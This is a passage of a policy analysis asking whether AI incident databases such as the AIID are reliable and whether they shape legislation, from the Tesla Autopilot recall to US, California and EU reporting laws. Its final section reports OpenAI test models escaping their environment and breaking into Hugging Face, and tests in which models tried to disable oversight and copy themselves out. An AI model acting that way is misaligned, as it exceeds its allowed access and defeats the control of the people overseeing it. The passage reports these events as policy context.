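If the press always missed the same proportion of cases, the trend would be right even though the total was too low. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument when they compare two years. The argument is reasonable for a harm that gets steady coverage, but much weaker for one that suddenly gets much more attention, as chatbot suicides did.

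In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tested whether policymakers could use the records to study AI's effects on American workers. AIM had tagged 600 US incidents since January 2023 as affecting workers. Many concerned arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes over AI had attracted heavy coverage. The tag "workers" covered both people whose jobs AI might replace and people who build AI systems. It also mixed present harms with predictions, since AIM had marked 35 percent of the incidents as future threats.

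The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its news reports for words such as "hiring" and "workplace". The searches found about 126 incidents, but only 57 were about AI's effects on labour. "Scheduling" returned six incidents, all relevant, while "compensation" returned 33, of which 11 were relevant. Ledford concluded that the trackers were not detailed and reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers.

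The searches date from August 2024, and both databases have grown a great deal since. Better search tools could fix part of the problem, but they couldn't find stories that no newspaper ran. A database that depends on news will tend to miss the harms that most need tracking, which weakens the case for using one to draw attention to slow and scattered harms like the Starbucks schedules.

### Deciding what counts as one incident

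Incidents can also be hard to count and date, a problem that would remain even if the press covered everything. Paeth and colleagues, writing as editors of the AIID, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. The AIID lists the scandal as one incident, though an editor could defend a separate entry for every family. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm came into use, and the harm to the families continued after officials stopped using it.

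Other harms are hard to trace to any individual. One AIID entry covers a finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It isn't clear that any particular viewer was worse off, but such recommendations could still damage a country's politics. The editors chose to include cases like this but admit that these are perhaps the hardest to compare with others. The number of entries therefore reflects editorial decisions as much as harms, since the Dutch scandal, the YouTube finding and a minor car crash each count as one.

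Paeth and colleagues doubt that mandatory reporting would remove the uncertainty. A company may not have kept the relevant logs, or a customer may have modified the system. To show that AI caused a harm, an investigator also has to judge what would have happened without it. They note that aviation and cybersecurity face similar uncertainty and collect reports anyway. They recommend recording how sure an analyst is of each fact, as one of the AIID's classification schemes does by separating known causes from potential ones. This works well for studying individual cases but helps much less with trends, because labelling a cause as uncertain doesn't settle how many incidents there were.

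### Who responds to an incident

Cambridge researchers Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka used the AIID to study what people do after an incident. For *From Incidents to Insights*, they analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. The AIID's editors had begun tagging official responses in 2023. These are public statements in which a developer or deployer directly acknowledges an incident. The editors hoped companies would supply the technical details missing from the news.

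The editors had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents as responses, but only five fitted the definition. One was Microsoft's blog post after its chatbot Tay began tweeting racist messages. Another was a company's incident report after its security robot hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. None of the five contained enough technical detail for other developers to learn much, and no company appears to have submitted a response itself. Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to say little.

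Most of the other tagged reports recorded comments to journalists or the reactions of victims, parents, campaigners and legislators. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with responses. About four-fifths of these anonymous incidents involved deepfakes. Incidents in which the same organisation built and used the system made up 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of the incidents with responses.

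Richards and colleagues suggest that people demand new laws most loudly when they have nobody to hold responsible. That is plausible, but it rests on only about 14 incidents (29 percent of 48), and one of them, involving deepfake nudes at a New Jersey high school, accounts for 21 of the tagged reports. Deepfakes of schoolgirls and film stars might provoke the same outrage even if everyone knew who had made them. In contrast, among the cases where a government body had used a system built by someone else, some of which involved wrongful arrests, the researchers found just one response, from Detroit's police.

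Researchers who studied the AI Incident Database (AIID) conclude that it falls short of its original aim of helping engineers. They argue that it is now mainly valuable as a record of how companies, the public and lawmakers react when AI causes harm. They caution that the AIID contains only a small fraction of the incidents in the news, almost all from English-language sources. The number of reports about an incident is also a poor measure of public interest, since one prolific contributor told them that the search for articles ended when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

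If these findings are right, the database is better suited to studying how policy responds to harm than to guiding that response. It also contains a disproportionate number of controversial cases, so a study of lawmakers based on it would probably overrepresent famous scandals relative to reforms that drew little attention.

### The case for using them anyway

The people who run the trackers don't claim that their records are complete. The AI Incident Database (2026) says it captures "always a fraction" of what happens, and the OECD calls its reports a useful starting point for building an evidence base. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the harm on record sets a minimum for the true amount. They think so much goes unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound.

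A minimum count of harms is enough for some decisions. A government that doubts whether chatbots have ever contributed to a suicide needs a few well-documented cases, not a rate. Specific cases also show how a harm happened, which helps officials decide what to measure. However, the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms, so its count is a minimum only if the allegations are true. A minimum also can't show which of two harms is more common, or whether a rule has worked.

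People who work on AI risk and safety want better figures. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 of them, 31 in video interviews and 11 in writing. Those in government said even a lower bound would help with risk assessments and briefing other departments. An EU policy adviser wanted a central source on how risks change over time, to support updates to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Campaigners thought proof of a growing harm would make their case much more persuasive to the few people with the power to act.

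In a follow-up survey of 44 people, 29 of whom had also taken part in the consultations, 42 said they would use the results on a dashboard if they could trust them. Most respondents worked in industry or research, and only four worked in government. The researchers say that respondents found it hard to tell which risks were growing, but 23 of the 44 chose the "easy" end of the scale printed in the paper. Either the scale is printed backwards or the need is less pressing than the interviews suggest. The respondents asked for trends adjusted for exposure, which neither the AIID nor AIM provides.

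## Whether recorded incidents reach lawmakers

If incident records influence lawmakers, then bills, hearings and official reports should contain some trace of it, most obviously a citation of a database or its counts. The record must also predate the proposal it is said to have influenced. It is hardest to establish whether the proposal would have been made without the record.

Citations can overstate or understate a database's influence on legislation. Sponsors can cite a database for a bill they had already decided on, but records can also reach lawmakers without anyone citing them. McGregor points out that the Guardian relied on the AIID's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". A legislator who drafted a bill after reading that article would probably cite the Guardian, if they cited anything.

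The text of a bill also shows little about lawmakers' motives. Three federal bills from the summer of 2026 would require or invite reports about AI failures. None names a database, but that means little because none has a findings section, where Congress sometimes gives its reasons for a law. Press releases are better evidence of motives because sponsors use them to make their case.

### Standards, hearings and lobbying

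The most specific claim of influence comes from McGregor, who wrote in June 2026 that the AIID helped lay the foundations of the OECD's reporting template, and that the template then "kicked off" work on incident standards at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The AIID's influence on the template is well supported, since it was one of the template's four sources. The only evidence that the template prompted the standards work is McGregor's statement, and ETSI and ISO had other reasons to take up the subject, including the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. Even if McGregor is right, the AIID passed on a way of describing incidents, and neither body needed to know how many there had been.

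In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, used the OECD's definition of an AI incident in its *Generative AI Profile* (2024), a guide to managing the risks of generative AI. The guide also mentions the public incident databases, but mainly to note that their operators decide case by case what to track.

CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified to the House Science Committee in June 2023 (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript House Hearing on AI Advancing Innovation in the National Interest*). In March 2024, Dixon and Frase complained that the US still had no concerted effort to collect incidents and use them in policy. Two senators proposed a public database of AI safety and security incidents that May, and the House Science Committee approved a bill on incident reporting in September. This sequence is consistent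 with CSET having persuaded lawmakers, but other groups were making the same argument at the time.

Some of those groups cited flaws in the existing databases as a reason to build a better one. In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists objected that the OECD's monitor had no proper taxonomy of incidents and that both it and the AIID depended on continued support from the organisations behind them. Robusto, in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a voluntary federal hub that would take "inspiration" from the AIID, but whose main models were NASA's aviation system and the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's catalogue of security holes in software. Robusto dismissed existing AI records as mostly a list of what the media covered. By December 2025 the Future Society, the Center for Data Innovation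 and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI also supported a federal database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

People who lobby Congress know the AIID and have borrowed its idea. It has therefore influenced the discussion of whether governments should keep records, but this doesn't show that anything in the records has changed a rule about AI.

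### The Tesla recall

The best example of a regulator acting on accumulated records comes from cars. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system after identifying 11 crashes since 2018 at scenes where emergency vehicles were working. Over the next two years the agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and focused on 322 of them. It concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers paying attention. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the country, and added warnings through a software update. Tesla disputed the agency's analysis.

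This case does well on all the tests. The crash records came first, the agency relied on them, and no single crash prompted the recall. It is hard to believe that Tesla would have recalled two million cars without the investigation.

The Tesla case is much weaker evidence for the AIID, though, because NHTSA could compel Tesla to hand over crash data and didn't need press reports. In June 2021, about six weeks before the investigation opened, the agency ordered companies to report crashes involving driver assistance. That order can't have been the source of the 11 crashes that prompted the investigation, but it brought in more cases later.

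NHTSA also already had the legal power to get a recall if it could show a safety defect. A few hundred similar crashes can show one, even if nobody knows how many miles the cars drove. A legislature has no such threshold and doesn't have to act, however many wrongful arrests or suicides linked to chatbots are recorded.

The response was also slow. The NTSB had urged carmakers in 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Florida, to monitor drivers better and restrict where they could use such systems. NHTSA kept using the records after the recall. More crashes occurred in cars that had received the update, and in April 2024 the agency opened a second inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Incident records are well suited to checking a fix, which can't be done from a single shocking case.

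### Laws that create records

Governments' interest in incident data is easy to document. Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) in the U.S. House of Representatives that September. The bill would have had NIST update the National Vulnerability Database to cover AI and study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed. The Science Committee approved it by voice vote, and LegiList's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no later action before that Congress ended.

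Ross tried again on 18 June 2026 with H.R. 9333, which replaced "incident" in the earlier bill's title with "flaw". A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that it was one of ten bills the committee approved that day, most of them unanimously. The vote therefore suggests that the bill was uncontroversial, but perhaps not that members were enthusiastic about it.

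The bill's substance changed along with its title. The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AMENDMENT IN THE NATURE OF A SUBSTITUTE TO H.R. 9333* (2026), would create a national database of AI flaws. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone or something violate a safety or security policy, whether or not harm follows, which closely resembles a standard definition of a software vulnerability. For incidents, NIST would only bring people together to consider a voluntary reporting process and to assess whether tracking incidents is useful and worth the cost. The builders of the AIID assume that it is, while the bill leaves the question open. NIST would have three years to report to Congress.

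The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross justified the bill by pointing to the National Vulnerability Database, which organisations around the world use to find and fix security problems. It gave no tally of harms from AI. Ross's office had made the same comparison in 2024. The success of this record from another field seems to have persuaded the sponsors. The bill also starts from security, as McGregor advises governments to do. McGregor says the AIID's researchers have published on flaw reporting, among other subjects, so their ideas may have reached the drafters without a citation.

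Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, took a stricter approach a week after Ross. His bill, H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department within seven days. They would have to report models that try to evade human control, thefts of model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), the discovery of certain dangerous capabilities, and near misses that only luck prevented from becoming serious. The department would pass the reports to congressional leaders within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the danger was imminent.

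To address companies' fear of lawsuits, Moran's bill would prevent anyone from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it or demanding it during discovery. Governments also could not use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a threat to national security or public safety. These protections should make companies more willing to report, but they would also limit regulators' use of the reports to fix a pattern that congressional leaders had learned about. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, argues that government has no formal way to find out when something goes wrong, but gives no count of what has gone wrong so far.

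California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. From January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and governor an annual summary, with the details anonymised and combined. This summary is the nearest thing in American law to the indicator that the database builders have in mind, but legislators have not yet received one. It may also contain very little. Mengesha and colleagues note that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to only a handful of companies and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. The summary would therefore leave out wrongful arrests and ordinary deepfakes.

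The EU's AI Act covers incident reporting in two articles. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under Article 73, reports on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, go to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues find that each report can trigger an investigation, but that nobody is required to combine or publish the reports. They also think the definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

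| Measure | Reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9720 (Ross, 2024) | Study of voluntary incident reporting | Lapsed when that Congress ended |
| H.R. 9333 (Ross, 2026) | Voluntary, for flaws; incidents to be considered | Approved in committee in June 2026; no House vote by mid-September |
| H.R. 9477 (Moran, 2026) | Mandatory, within 7 days | Referred to a House committee in June 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Mandatory, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
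| New York's RAISE Act | Mandatory, for a few large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Mandatory, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Has applied since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mandatory, for high-risk systems | Tied to high-risk rules that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone |

Ross's bill is one of many AI bills that have stalled. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Moran's bill had gone no further than the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

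Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced stop states from placing new incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed in November to let states keep stricter rules, but had not published new bill text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

These measures to record AI incidents show that legislators in Washington, Sacramento, Albany and Brussels want to know more about AI failures. They don't show that existing incident records led to the measures, and if anything they suggest that lawmakers find those records inadequate. Counting SB 53 as a success for incident data would be circular, since its first summary hasn't yet reached the legislature.

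### The Westfield deepfakes

In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys at the school had used AI to make fake nude images of them. One of the girls, a 14-year-old, began campaigning for new laws with her mother. In January 2024 they went to Washington to support a federal bill against such images. In April 2025 New Jersey made it a crime to create or share harmful deepfakes. The following month, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. The federal law's sponsors also drew on a similar case at a school in Texas.

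This looks like a focusing event of the kind Kingdon and Birkland describe, except that at least one member of Congress already saw a problem. In May 2023, five months before the images came to light in Westfield, Joseph Morelle, a New York congressman, had introduced the federal bill that the family supported. The girls' case gave the bill's supporters identifiable victims to point to, and it gave legislators from New Jersey a reason to care about the bill.

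Earlier records could have contributed to that initial worry. The AIID already held deepfake cases, and researchers and journalists had been writing about fake pornography for years. But the family's campaign relied on personal testimony and would have been just as powerful without any database. The AIID's entry on Westfield, incident 597, is mainly useful as a history of what followed, and *From Incidents to Insights* treats it that way. In this case, the lawmaking mostly influenced the database, rather than the reverse.

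### The AI Kill Switch Act

While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, they got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident.

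The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) said that the bill addressed the problems behind "two recent incidents": the OpenAI breach and a case in which the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking skills. Its only supporting statistic came from a poll in which 86 percent of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability.

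But the text that the sponsors released, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), bears a time stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. As with Morelle's bill, a draft evidently existed before the event, and the disclosure was a good moment to introduce it.

The text also fits the OpenAI breach badly. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in an internal test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion requires a controlled environment, and that models inside another company's computers have left it. Still, a bill written in response to this breach would surely have made clear whether the exclusion applied. Moran's reporting bill from June probably fits better,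 since it would require developers to report dangerous hacking capabilities, including those they discover in tests.

Neither sponsor's office mentioned any earlier incident records, so it is unclear whether such records shaped either bill. One supporter quoted in the release, from the Future of Life Institute, pointed to controlled tests in which models had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Experiments like these are a third possible source of concern, alongside running counts and shocking events. They can alert lawmakers to a danger before it has hurt anyone, without a database built from news of harm.

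The breach has not led to a law either. Lieu said in November that Congress could pass his bill before its session ended, but Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a kill-switch bill in September, with no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).
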